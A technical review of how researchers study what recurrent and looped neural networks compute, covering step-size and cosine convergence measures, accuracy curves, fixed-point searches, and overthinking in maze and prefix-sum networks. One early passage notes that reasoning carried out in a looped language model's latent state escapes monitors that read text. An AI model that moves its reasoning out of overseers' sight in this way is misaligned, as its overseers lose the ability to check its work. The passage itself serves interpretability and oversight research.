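# What recurrent networks compute: the evidence from latent convergence and accuracy at each iteration

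## Recurrent networks and the two measurements

A recurrent neural network repeatedly applies one block of weights to its own internal state. An ordinary feedforward network passes its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Current language models consist mostly of transformer layers, and a network that repeats a group of these layers is usually called a looped transformer. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, traces the idea of recurrence from neural networks of the 1970s to recent looped language models.

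Much of the evidence about what a recurrent network computes comes from measuring whether its internal state stops changing and how its accuracy changes with the number of times its recurrent block runs. Both measurements require little more than running the network and storing some numbers, and researchers have drawn large conclusions from them.

In symbols, the network follows the rule

h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)

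where x is the input, F is the block, and h_t is the latent state, the vector or array of numbers that the block updates. One application of F is an iteration; papers also say loop, step, recurrence or segment. The weights inside F stay the same throughout. A readout turns a latent state into an answer, and since every h_t has the same shape, the readout works after any iteration and not only after the last.

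Large models add parts around this core. In the general notation of *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), a few ordinary layers (the prelude) convert the input into a representation. Each iteration may mix this representation into the state before the block updates it, and a few more ordinary layers (the coda) convert the last state into an output. The mixing and the block make up F, and the coda is part of the readout.

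Recurrence can be over time or in depth. In recurrence over time, a new input arrives at each step, h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t), as when a network reads a sentence word by word, and the length of the input fixes the number of steps. In recurrence in depth, the network works on the same x throughout, and the number of iterations can be chosen freely. The two are the same when the input over time stays constant, so methods for studying one often carry over to the other. A looped language model uses both, since it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and runs its block several times for each token. Here, "iteration" refers only to the repeated runs of the block.

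### What an iteration might contribute

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained a single transformer layer, looped twelve times, to add 32 three-digit numbers. It got 99.6 percent of the sums right, while a single layer applied once got 0.0 percent. The comparison shows that the twelve iterations together matter, but not what each one does.

A recurrent network may carry out step t of an algorithm at iteration t, so that a problem with more steps needs more iterations. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of written-out reasoning with T iterations. Their proof shows that some choice of weights can do this, but training may find a different one. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) reports signs of a discrete step-by-step procedure in trained networks, though only for certain problems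 and inputs.

Another possibility is refinement, in which the network has a rough answer early and each iteration improves it. An iteration may also do nothing except preserve an answer the network has already finished computing. The first two possibilities can both be true, since some algorithms work by refining a guess. One network may also do different things on different inputs. For example, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that one language model had the answer to an easy question about a capital city after the first iteration, but its answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth.

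What recurrent networks compute is a practical question for looped language models such as Huginn and Ouro. A conventional reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text that people can read, though the text is not always faithful to the computation. A looped model does part of this work in its latent state and never writes it down. Geiping and colleagues consider this an advantage because some reasoning is hard to put into words. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) points out the drawback that monitors that read text cannot detect such reasoning. It can only be inferred from the latent states and from the answers after each iteration.

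### Three loops for the square root of two

A toy example whose state is a single number shows how much the two measurements can differ. Suppose the task is to compute √2 = 1.41421…, and we compare three loops.

The Newton loop, h → ½(h + 2/h), is the classical method for square roots. The flipping loop, h → −½(h + 2/h), does the same but reverses the sign each time, and its readout is the absolute value |h|. The halving loop, h → ½h + ½, halves the distance between h and 1. The first two loops start from 1. The halving loop starts from 2 because it would stay at 1 if it started there.

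| Iteration | Newton loop | Flipping loop, state | Flipping loop, answer | Halving loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 1.4167 | 1.4167 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.4142 | −1.4142 | 1.4142 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 | 1.0625 |

The Newton loop converges to the correct answer, √2. This state is a fixed point, meaning that the block maps it to itself, since ½(√2 + 2/√2) = √2. It is also an attractor, meaning that nearby states move towards it. Every positive start leads to √2 but every negative start leads to −√2, so the loop is not path independent. A path-independent network reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state for a given input.

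The flipping loop gives exactly the same answers, but its state never settles because the loop has no real fixed point. The state approaches a limit cycle, a set of states visited repeatedly in the same order. Here those states are √2 and −√2, so the distance between successive states tends to 2√2, about 2.83. Anyone who looked only at the state would call this a failure to converge.

The halving loop converges to the same value from any start, so it is path independent, but that value is wrong. Its error is lowest after one iteration, at 0.09, and then rises to 0.16, 0.29 and 0.35, approaching 0.41 as the steps shrink. A fall in accuracy when a network runs for more iterations than it needs is called overthinking, and it happens here even though the loop converges.

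Convergence and correctness therefore need separate evidence. Of these three loops, the halving loop would pass a convergence test and the flipping loop would fail it.

### Measuring convergence

The most direct measure is the step size, ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖, which is the Euclidean distance between successive states. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) is one of many studies that track it. Since h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x), the step size is also the amount by which h_t fails to be a fixed point, so some papers call it the residual.

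A step size of zero means that the state is a fixed point, but a small step size does not guarantee that a fixed point is near. Suppose the block shrinks the distance between any two states to at most a fraction L of what it was, with L below 1. Then there is exactly one fixed point, and the current state lies within (step size)/(1 − L) of it. That distance can be up to twice the step size when L = ½, as in the halving loop, and up to a hundred times the step size when L = 0.99. Without such an L, the step size gives no bound on the distance. For example, steps of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on in one direction shrink towards zero, yet they move the state arbitrarily far. *Solve the Loop* (2026) derives geometric convergence for looped language models, with an error of at most L^T times the initial error after T iterations, but cautions that the assumption behind this bound holds only locally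 and may fail for a trained block.

In practice, researchers choose a threshold. Olszowiec and colleagues count a token as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter the size of its first ones. This is a reasonable working rule, but a state with very large first steps can meet it while still moving a good deal.

Even a real decline in step size has several possible explanations. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) reports that steps shrink quickly, typically within five to ten iterations, and calls this consistent with small, diminishing refinements. The decline is equally consistent with a network that completed its computation in the first few iterations and had nothing left to change.

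Relative step size, ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖ / ‖h_t‖, makes models of different scale comparable, but it depends on the length of the state. If a state keeps moving along a straight line at constant speed, its length keeps growing, so its relative step falls towards zero although it never slows down. Relative step size can also suggest a failure to converge when the direction of the state is settling. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small language models in which every block runs several times in a row. In a model trained with exactly two passes per block and then run for six, the length of the state grew by about 9 percent per pass. The relative step levelled off between 0.12 and 0.20, while the direction of the state was settling steadily.

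Cosine similarity measures only direction, so it is 1 when two states point the same way, whatever their lengths. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can mislead. In some untrained looped transformers, the state grew without limit until each new contribution from the block was too small by comparison to change its direction. Cosine similarity was then high, which the paper calls an illusion of convergence. Kolokolov, by contrast, argues that direction is the right thing to measure in models of this "pre-norm" type, because every layer rescales the state to a standard length before using it, so only the direction reaches the next layer.

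Direction is the right quantity for judging whether the layers downstream will receive something new, but not for judging whether the network has found a state that its block would leave unchanged. Neither measurement is a guide to whether the output is good. In Kolokolov's two-pass model, the prediction loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06 (lower is better) over the same extra passes in which the direction was settling. In a second training run the loss rose only to 3.43, so the size of the increase is not stable. These results come from a single-author preprint on models of about 46 to 110 million parameters, but they are enough to show that a settled state does not guarantee a good output.

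A smaller technical fault of cosine similarity is that a few dimensions with very large variance can dominate the sum. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) standardises the states before computing the similarity, which removes most of the distortion.

Kolokolov proposes measuring change in the output instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Geiping and colleagues use the same quantity to decide when to stop iterating. It is closer to what users care about, but it doesn't show whether the output is improving, and small changes can add up to a worse output. In the two-pass model, the divergence fell from 0.085 to 0.017 between the second and sixth passes while the loss got worse.

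Two studies, by Geiping and colleagues and by Blayney and colleagues, plot each state's distance from the state after 128 iterations, which they treat as an approximate end point. The distance must reach zero at iteration 128 whether or not the network has settled, so a fall near the end is not evidence of settling. A flat stretch near zero well before the end is much better evidence. For the flipping loop, the same plot would alternate between 0 and 2.83 forever. Geiping and colleagues also found tokens whose distance rose for a while before it fell.

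The last common measure is the spectral radius of the Jacobian of F, which describes how the block responds to small disturbances. The Jacobian is the matrix of F's partial derivatives with respect to the state, and its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. At a fixed point, a spectral radius below 1 means that sufficiently small disturbances eventually die out, and one above 1 means that some grow. For the halving loop, the spectral radius is ½. For the Newton loop at √2 it is 0, which is why that loop gains correct digits so fast.

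This holds only for small disturbances and only in the long run. There may be other attractors elsewhere, and even a small disturbance can grow before it fades. For example, if each iteration turns (a, b) into (½a + 10b, ½b), the spectral radius is ½, but a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (10, ½) after one iteration before it fades. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that the spectral radius of actual looped models is far below the operator norm, which gives the largest growth possible in a single iteration. The paper also distinguishes the spectral radius of the full Jacobian from that of the "carry", the part of the update that copies the old state forward with some decay. Published figures often refer to the carry, and the value for the full Jacobian is generally larger.

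Another limit applies to every measurement made after a network has settled. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that at a fixed point, skipping an iteration changes nothing and successive iterations look alike, because the state no longer moves. These tests give the same result whether the network did twenty distinct steps of work beforehand or only one, so evidence about that work has to come from the iterations before the state settles.

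### The accuracy curve

The accuracy curve plots the share of examples the readout gets right against the number of iterations. Some studies plot the average loss instead, which also reflects how much probability the network assigned to the correct answer.

Suppose a network attempts 100 puzzles, and its answer to each is wrong until some iteration and right from then on. If it solves five puzzles at each of twenty iterations, accuracy rises by five percentage points per iteration. The curve looks like gradual improvement, although no individual answer improved gradually. As long as solved puzzles stay solved, accuracy at each iteration is the share of puzzles first solved at or before it.

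Psychologists met this problem long ago in the study of learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's warning that an average curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual ones, and *Slow or sudden* describes how averaging over animals hid how quickly many of them went from novice to expert. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found the same pattern in a recurrent network that solves Sudoku. The average loss fell smoothly with each iteration, while the loss on a single puzzle typically stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, if it dropped at all. Average accuracy can also hide changes, because it stays level if ten answers become right while ten others become wrong. Olszowiec and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting the two kinds of change separately.

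Early points on the curve need special care because the readout may not have been trained on early states. This is so even though, as Olszowiec and colleagues argue, the architecture of a looped model allows every iteration to be read out without approximation, since every iteration ends at the same place in the network. Kolokolov's two-pass model had a loss of 4.96 when each block ran once and 2.92 when it ran twice. A model of the same size, trained with anywhere from one to six passes, scored 3.00 and 2.93. Kolokolov argues that training at one pass pushes most of the computation into that pass. Whatever the explanation, the steep initial drop in the two-pass model's loss reflects the training schedule at least as much as the difficulty of the task.

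The convergence time τ is a finer measure because it does not average over examples. Zhang and colleagues define it as the first iteration after which the decoded answer at a given position, such as a puzzle cell or an item in a sequence, stays the same for the rest of the run. Olszowiec and colleagues call it the decision iteration when the answer is a language model's next token. To two decimals, the Newton loop gives 1.00, 1.50, 1.42, 1.41 and 1.41 from then on, so τ = 3. The flipping loop has the same τ, although its state never stops changing. The halving loop has τ = 8, but it settles on the wrong answer, 1.00. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by computing τ only on inputs that the network solves. They also treat τ as an upper limit on when the computation finishes, because the result may become readable only some iterations later.

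### Input injection, probes and patching

Input injection means feeding the original input into the block again at every iteration; papers also call it recall or re-reading. The Newton loop has injection, since every iteration uses 2/h, where 2 is the number whose root it computes. Without injection, the input enters once, as the starting state, and is available only as long as the state preserves it. The halving loop got its 2 this way, and because it goes to 1 from every start, it would give the same answer for the root of 2, 9 or 100. Any path-independent loop without injection loses its input in the same way. Injection also affects whether a network settles. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer looped transformers and found that most designs settled with injection and none settled without it. Since a network can settle before it has learned anything, settling alone is poor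 evidence for a learned algorithm.

A linear probe tests whether the latent state contains some piece of information. The researcher freezes the network, collects states from many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict that information from them. Blayney and colleagues, for instance, train a probe at every layer of every iteration to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions, and score it on held-out questions. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. In the flipping loop, a probe could use the sign of h to tell with perfect accuracy whether the number of iterations so far is odd or even, although the readout discards the sign.

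Activation patching tests whether a computation uses a particular part of its latent state. The researcher stops a run at some iteration, replaces that part, often with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, then lets the run continue and observes what changes. In the flipping loop, reversing the sign at any point leaves every later answer unchanged, so the sign plays no part in the result. Zhang and colleagues use the method to check their interpretation of τ by replacing the state at one position and one iteration and recording which positions are wrong at the end. A change in the answer is good evidence that the replaced part mattered at that iteration. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because later iterations can correct the replacement. If someone sets the state of the Newton loop to 5 halfway through, the next values are 2.7, 1.72, 1.44 and then 1.41 again,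 even though each iteration computes its result from that one number.

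## Finding the fixed points of a network that stores three bits

Following one run of a network shows at most one of its fixed points, the states where it can come to rest. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced a way to look for the others. Sussillo and Barak studied small recurrent networks trained on tasks that unfold over time. Training specifies what such a network should do but not how, and they hypothesised that its fixed points, and its behaviour near them, would reveal how it does the task.

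Their main example is the three-bit flip-flop, a memory task with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, with occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore pulses on the other two. The three outputs have two possible values each, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations, and the network has to hold the current one until the next pulse.

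Between pulses the input is zero, so only the state can preserve what came before. The network therefore needs at least eight different long-run behaviours under the same input, and eight stable fixed points are the simplest way to get them. The points have to be stable because a pulse rarely puts the state exactly on one, and stability means the state then moves the rest of the way to it.

A fixed point of the flip-flop network is a stored memory, whereas in a network with recurrence in depth it is where a computation ends. A depth-recurrent network should ideally be path-independent, meaning that it reaches the same correct answer from any start. A path-independent flip-flop network would be useless because it would forget every pulse. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that decode to a wrong answer "spurious fixed points", and these are a problem in networks that solve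 Sudoku. In the flip-flop network, all eight memories are correct, each after a different history of pulses.

### The search

Running the network without input until it settles finds stable fixed points. It misses saddles, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, because almost every run that comes near a saddle eventually leaves. Running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel in every direction but also misses saddles.

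Sussillo and Barak instead search for states at which the network would barely move, by minimising

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

This version, from *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), is for networks that work in discrete steps. The original networks ran in continuous time, with speed in place of step size. Here q is half the squared step size at h, so it is zero at every fixed point, stable or not. The researcher can evaluate q at any state, including states where the network would never stay, and adjust h to reduce q without changing the weights.

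A one-bit memory whose state is a single number shows the difference between running a network and moving downhill on q. The rule h → 1.5h − 0.5h³ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the state moves away from 0, through 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33, to 0.998 after eight iterations. Moving downhill on q from the same start leads to 0 instead.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Hold the input constant. For the flip-flop, Sussillo and Barak set it to zero, because the pulses are brief and the aim is to understand what happens between them.
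2. Collect starting states. They ran the trained network through every possible one-bit switch and picked 600 of the visited states at random. One start is not enough because q can have many separate minima.
3. Minimise q from each start and keep the states where it ends at or near zero. Their numerical tolerance for fixed points was 10⁻³⁰. They call a minimum clearly above the tolerance a ghost: the state slows down there but does not stop.
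4. Linearise around each point h*. For a small displacement δ, F(h* + δ, x) ≈ h* + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at h*.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of J. Each iteration multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, so the test for the spectral radius now applies to each direction separately: stable below 1, unstable above 1, and slow close to 1. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the state also rotates.

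In the one-bit example, the Jacobian is 1.5 − 1.5h². It equals 1.5 at the middle point, which is unstable, and 0 at the two memories, which are stable. In continuous time, a direction is instead stable if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies step 4. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that a nonlinear system close to a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation if the point is hyperbolic, which in discrete time means that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. The same paper reports that non-hyperbolic points have not caused major trouble in practice. They matter in principle for memory, however, because a network that stores a continuous quantity perfectly needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

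### Eight memories and the saddles between them

The trained flip-flop network had 1,000 units, and the search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable and corresponded to the eight memories. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The remaining two had four unstable directions each.

A saddle with one unstable direction can control a switch between two memories. The stable directions draw in states from a large region, and the unstable direction then sends them one way or the other. The states that go to neither side, because they converge to the saddle itself, form part of the boundary between the two basins of attraction. (A basin is the set of all states that lead to a given attractor.)

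Sussillo and Barak tested this on the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the size of the pulse in small increments from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory, until the pulse was large enough to send the state to the new one. In the one-bit example, a pulse of 0.9 moves the state from −1 to −0.1, and it then falls back to −1, while a pulse of 1.1 moves it to 0.1, and it then continues to 1.

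The pulse experiment is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone because it is an intervention, but the paper shows it for only one of the 24 one-bit switches. The map is still useful because it gives information about all eight memories and about how large a disturbance would erase the current one. A single run that ends at one memory can't provide this, even though its step size there is zero.

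The two fixed points with four unstable directions each appeared to connect three memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them. Some pairs of memories also had more than one saddle between them. Three independent copies of the one-bit example would instead have 27 fixed points arranged in a cube: 8 stable points at the corners, 12 saddles on the edges, 6 saddles on the faces with two unstable directions each, and one at the centre with three. The trained network had the 8 stable corners but a different set of fixed points between them.

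Later work suggests this is typical. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks of four architectures on the same task. They turned each network's fixed points into a graph by starting the state near each point 100 times and recording where it went. The graphs were very similar across architectures, though the geometry of the states differed considerably. The comparison somewhat overstates the agreement because it left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10 percent of the total.

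*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) gives a more detailed count of fixed points for networks with only a few nonlinear units. Their state space divides into regions where the update is exactly linear, so each region's candidate fixed point can be found by solving a linear equation. The successful three-bit networks had all eight corners of the ideal cube, but those trained directly at small size had only about 24 percent of its other points in the expected places. Training a larger network first and then simplifying it raised this to 41 percent. The task evidently constrains the positions of the memories much more tightly than those of the saddles.

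For other tasks, even the fixed points can differ between networks. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) finds a lot of variation among networks that have to remember an angle. A network can approximate the required ring of memories with a ring of fixed points or with a limit cycle.

### Slow points and a line attractor

A network would need infinitely many fixed points to store an angle, or any other continuous quantity, perfectly. Trained networks often use slow points instead, where the state moves too little to matter during the task. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it had to remember two continuous values. Their search found only two fixed points, but it also found a two-dimensional surface of slow points. They traced the drift along this surface by running the network for 1,000 seconds, whereas a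 normal trial took about 30.

Linearisation also works at a slow point if the linear term is larger than both the leftover drift and the curvature of F, so the search can stop once q falls below a chosen cutoff.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this approach on networks that read reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. Their main example was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, trained on Yelp reviews. With the input at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points that lay along a curve. Such a curve is called a line attractor because the state moves quickly towards it but can rest almost anywhere along it. The state's position on the curve stores how positive the review has been so far.

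The eigenvalues support this interpretation. A displacement with eigenvalue λ takes 1/|ln |λ|| steps to shrink to about 37 percent of its size. This was around 1,000 words for the slowest direction (λ ≈ 0.999) and around 100 for the next two. Over an average review of about 175 words, a displacement in the slowest direction keeps about 84 percent of its size, while one in either of the next two keeps about 17 percent. The slowest direction ran along the curve. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along it, and neutral words had little effect.

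From this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network mostly counts positive and negative words. This is plausible but incomplete, because the LSTM reached 95.05 percent accuracy on the Yelp reviews, against 93.37 percent for a simple model that ignores word order. Counting cannot explain that difference, and they suggest that the network may also handle phrases such as "not bad".

The linearised network also approximated the real one poorly. Its error was about 10 percent for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a review and made its classifications much worse. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 percent of the LSTM's accuracy, so the poor classifications were due to the approximation rather than the limited capacity of linear models.

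### What the search can miss

This kind of search can prove that a fixed point exists, but not that there are no others. The results depend on the starting states, which vary widely between studies. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses 10,000 starting states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six for each rhythm: one based on the network's average activity and five slightly disturbed copies of it. Six may be enough to find a fixed point near the rhythm, but the search could easily miss any that are further away.

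Researchers also choose the threshold. *JEDI* (2026) sets its speed tolerance to 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. Some papers divide q by the number of units or leave out the factor ½, so the same threshold can correspond to different speeds in different studies.

Exact methods exist for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) builds on SCYFI, an algorithm that locates fixed points and cycles in these networks. The computation SCYFI needs grows polynomially, and often only linearly, with the size of the state. The paper's method starts from the saddles and traces the boundaries between basins. It recovered the boundary between two choices in a 15-dimensional decision network, but it will miss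 a boundary if the initial search misses the saddle.

The boundaries matter because the fixed points alone do not show which disturbances will change a memory. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) trains a second neural network to find them. This network learns a function that grows exponentially along every run as the state approaches an attractor. A state on the boundary never reaches an attractor, so the function is zero there. In a three-unit network that stored two bits, a push aimed straight at another memory failed to switch the state, but a push of the same size aimed using the boundary succeeded. The method also found the boundary in a system with only limit cycles, where a search for fixed points finds nothing. In a 64-unit network that stored one bit, its predictions closely matched simulations, but even a well-trained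 function is not guaranteed to put the boundary in the right place.

Changing inputs are another difficulty because each map of fixed points is valid for only one input. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input, and had to search for fixed points separately for each input. Every search found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, where the state never rested, with two unstable directions whose eigenvalues closely predicted the frequency. In the sentiment networks, a new word arrives at every step, so the map for zero input describes a condition that does not occur while the network reads. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore added a linear term for each word's effect on the state. Noise inside a network can also shift its fixed points, so *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) uses a modified search.

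The full procedure is hard to use on looped language models mainly because their state is so large. It contains a vector for every token, so with 1,000 tokens and 2,000 numbers per vector, the state has two million entries and its Jacobian has four trillion. Numerical methods can estimate the largest eigenvalues without writing out the whole matrix, but the search for fixed points would still have to start again for each prompt, because each prompt is a different x.

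## Prefix-sum and maze networks run for longer than in training

Networks with recurrence in depth allow a simpler experiment than a search for fixed points. Researchers can give the network harder inputs than those used in training, run it for more iterations, and see whether accuracy rises. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this experiment. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the benchmark.

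Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on three tasks and tested them on harder examples. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones up to and including that position is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on strings of up to 48 bits. In the maze task, the network marks the shortest path through a picture of a maze. It trained on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and was tested on 13×13 mazes. In the chess task, the network marks the piece to move and its destination. It trained on 600,000 puzzles with low difficulty ratings from the website Lichess and was tested on puzzles with higher ratings. An answer counts as correct only if every bit or pixel is correct.

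The networks were convolutional, so each layer computes the new value at a position from that position and its neighbours, and the network accepts inputs of any size. The repeated block had four layers, with one layer before it and three after it, so a network run for ten iterations is 44 layers deep. For comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with the same arrangement of layers but separate weights for each layer.

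At an equal depth of 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 31 percent of the 40-bit strings and the feed-forward networks solved 25 percent. With more iterations than in training, the recurrent networks solved over 90 percent of the harder strings. Feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers never exceeded 53 percent on 40-bit strings or 27 percent on 44-bit strings. Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70 percent with five more iterations. The gains on chess were modest.

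### What a rising curve is evidence of

An algorithm such as breadth-first search repeats the same step more times on a larger problem. A memorised mapping from inputs to answers has no such step, so there is no reason for extra iterations to help it. A network that solves harder inputs when it runs for longer therefore looked as if it had learned an algorithm.

Two other observations suggested the same thing. Schwarzschild and colleagues read out a network's answer to a 40-bit string after each iteration. The early bits settled first and the last bits last, as they would in a program that works through the string in order. A network trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations needed only four to solve every 16-bit test string. Even so, Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that their results raised a question more than they answered one.

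One reason for caution is that information in these networks travels only one position per layer. The last output bit of a 44-bit string depends on an input bit 43 positions away. With nine iterations the network has only 40 layers, so that input bit cannot affect the last output bit, and the network can only guess it. If the network is to solve such strings by any method, its accuracy has to rise with further iterations.

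Schwarzschild and colleagues considered this explanation and replied that feed-forward networks with the same reach did much worse. That shows that reach is not sufficient, but reach can still account for part of the rise, and their maze results suggest that it does. Dilated filters, which skip positions and so reach further per layer, raised the accuracy of 20-layer recurrent networks from 13 to 34 percent without extra iterations. Later studies trained looped transformers on prefix sums. These avoid the limit because attention can connect distant positions directly.

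The early part of the curve can also reflect the training schedule, as in Kolokolov's two-pass model. In one chess example, the network gave every square the same confidence after the first iteration, and the outputs of iterations 2 to 14 looked much the same. However, training had only required an answer at the last iteration. The part of the curve beyond the training length is more informative.

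Finally, a larger input is not the same as a longer computation. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, separate the two by testing on inputs of fixed size that need more rounds of reasoning. In their experiments, networks that could find connections in graphs of the training sizes failed completely on larger graphs. On Sudoku, where the grid size is fixed, their main network trained with 16 iterations solved 19 percent of a harder class of puzzles after 16 iterations and 34 percent after more. This is better evidence of useful extra computation than a rise in accuracy on longer strings, although they chose the number of iterations that worked best on those same test puzzles. Chess is the only task in the original benchmark with inputs of fixed size, and it showed the smallest gains. It is also unclear whether puzzles that people find harder need more steps.

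### Overthinking and its two remedies

Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that accuracy could fall when a network ran for more iterations. They trained wider networks on the same tasks with at most 30 iterations. The original design reached 95 percent on 48-bit strings at iteration 42 and 86 percent on 13×13 mazes at iteration 40, and then its accuracy collapsed, which they called overthinking. This happened even on 24-bit strings, which are easier than the training data, so difficult inputs were not the cause. The 2021 curves had partly hidden the problem because they used the answer from whichever iteration had the highest confidence.

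Their first remedy was recall, the form of input injection described earlier, which keeps the problem available to the network even if the state is damaged. An extra convolutional layer reduces the combined state and input to the state's usual shape.

The other remedy, the progressive loss, changes the training. With a maximum of 30 iterations, one training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number n from 0 to 29 and a random number k from 1 to 30 − n, for example n = 12 and k = 7.
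2. Run the network for 12 iterations without tracking gradients, so that training treats the resulting state as a given starting point.
3. Run it for 7 more iterations and compute the loss on the answer. The gradient passes through these 7 iterations only.
4. Separately, run the network from the beginning for all 30 iterations and compute the ordinary loss.
5. Update the weights using (1 − α) times the ordinary loss plus α times the progressive loss.

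The best α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. Because the starting point varies, the block has to improve whatever partial answer the state contains and cannot rely on behaviour that works only at a particular iteration. When Bansal and colleagues always set n to 0, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90 percent instead of 97, though results varied considerably between training runs.

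The table gives peak accuracy in percent for networks trained on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes.

| Recall | Progressive loss | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No | Yes | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Yes | No | 96.2 | 82.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 97.1 | 97.3 |

On the strings, recall made most of the difference to accuracy, while the progressive loss moved the peak from iteration 466 to iteration 237. With recall, each iteration has five layers, so the last bit of a 512-bit string cannot depend on the first until iteration 102. The need for more than 30 iterations is therefore built into the architecture. The impressive part is that the same block still worked after several times as many repetitions as in training. The best maze networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and one example of size 801×801 took 20,000 iterations. (A caption in the paper gives 10,000,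 but only 20,000 matches the stated depth of 100,004 layers.)

These averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99 percent accuracy on the training data, including about half of those trained on chess. Results also vary more in newer experiments. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) trained chess networks with recall but without the progressive loss. Accuracy peaked at 81 percent at iteration 30 and fell to 1 percent by iteration 50. In a sample of 512 puzzles, the network found the right move at some iteration for 85 percent but had lost it by the end in every case. Training with the progressive loss kept accuracy at 83 percent.

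It made much less difference on 31×31 mazes, where average accuracy was 74 percent without it and 75 percent with it. The 74 percent average is misleading, because one run solved nearly every maze and another levelled off at about 48 percent. *DART*'s method, which softens the target answers and adds a second network to score the outputs, reached 99.9 percent.

Varying the number of iterations in training seems to help other architectures too. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped transformers trained this way resisted overthinking in all three training runs.

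### Changing the state in the middle of a run

Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the network's state. On 13×13 mazes, the network with both remedies solved every maze, in 22 iterations on average. It took 25 when they added random noise to the state after the first iteration, and 22 when they replaced that state with zeros. They then ran the network for 50 iterations on one maze and transferred the resulting state to a run on another maze, which the network solved in 29 iterations on average. Networks without recall solved no mazes in any of the three tests.

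Recovery shows that the answer depends on the maze supplied at each iteration and not on the history of the state. The network relies on neither a particular starting state nor an internal count of iterations. Recovery is a much stronger result than a flat accuracy curve, which would also occur if the state simply stopped changing.

The swap reveals little about the method, however. Recovering from the wrong maze took slightly longer than solving the maze from scratch, so the network may have overwritten the old answer and started again. Networks without recall were bound to fail after the swap because the state had held their only copy of the maze.

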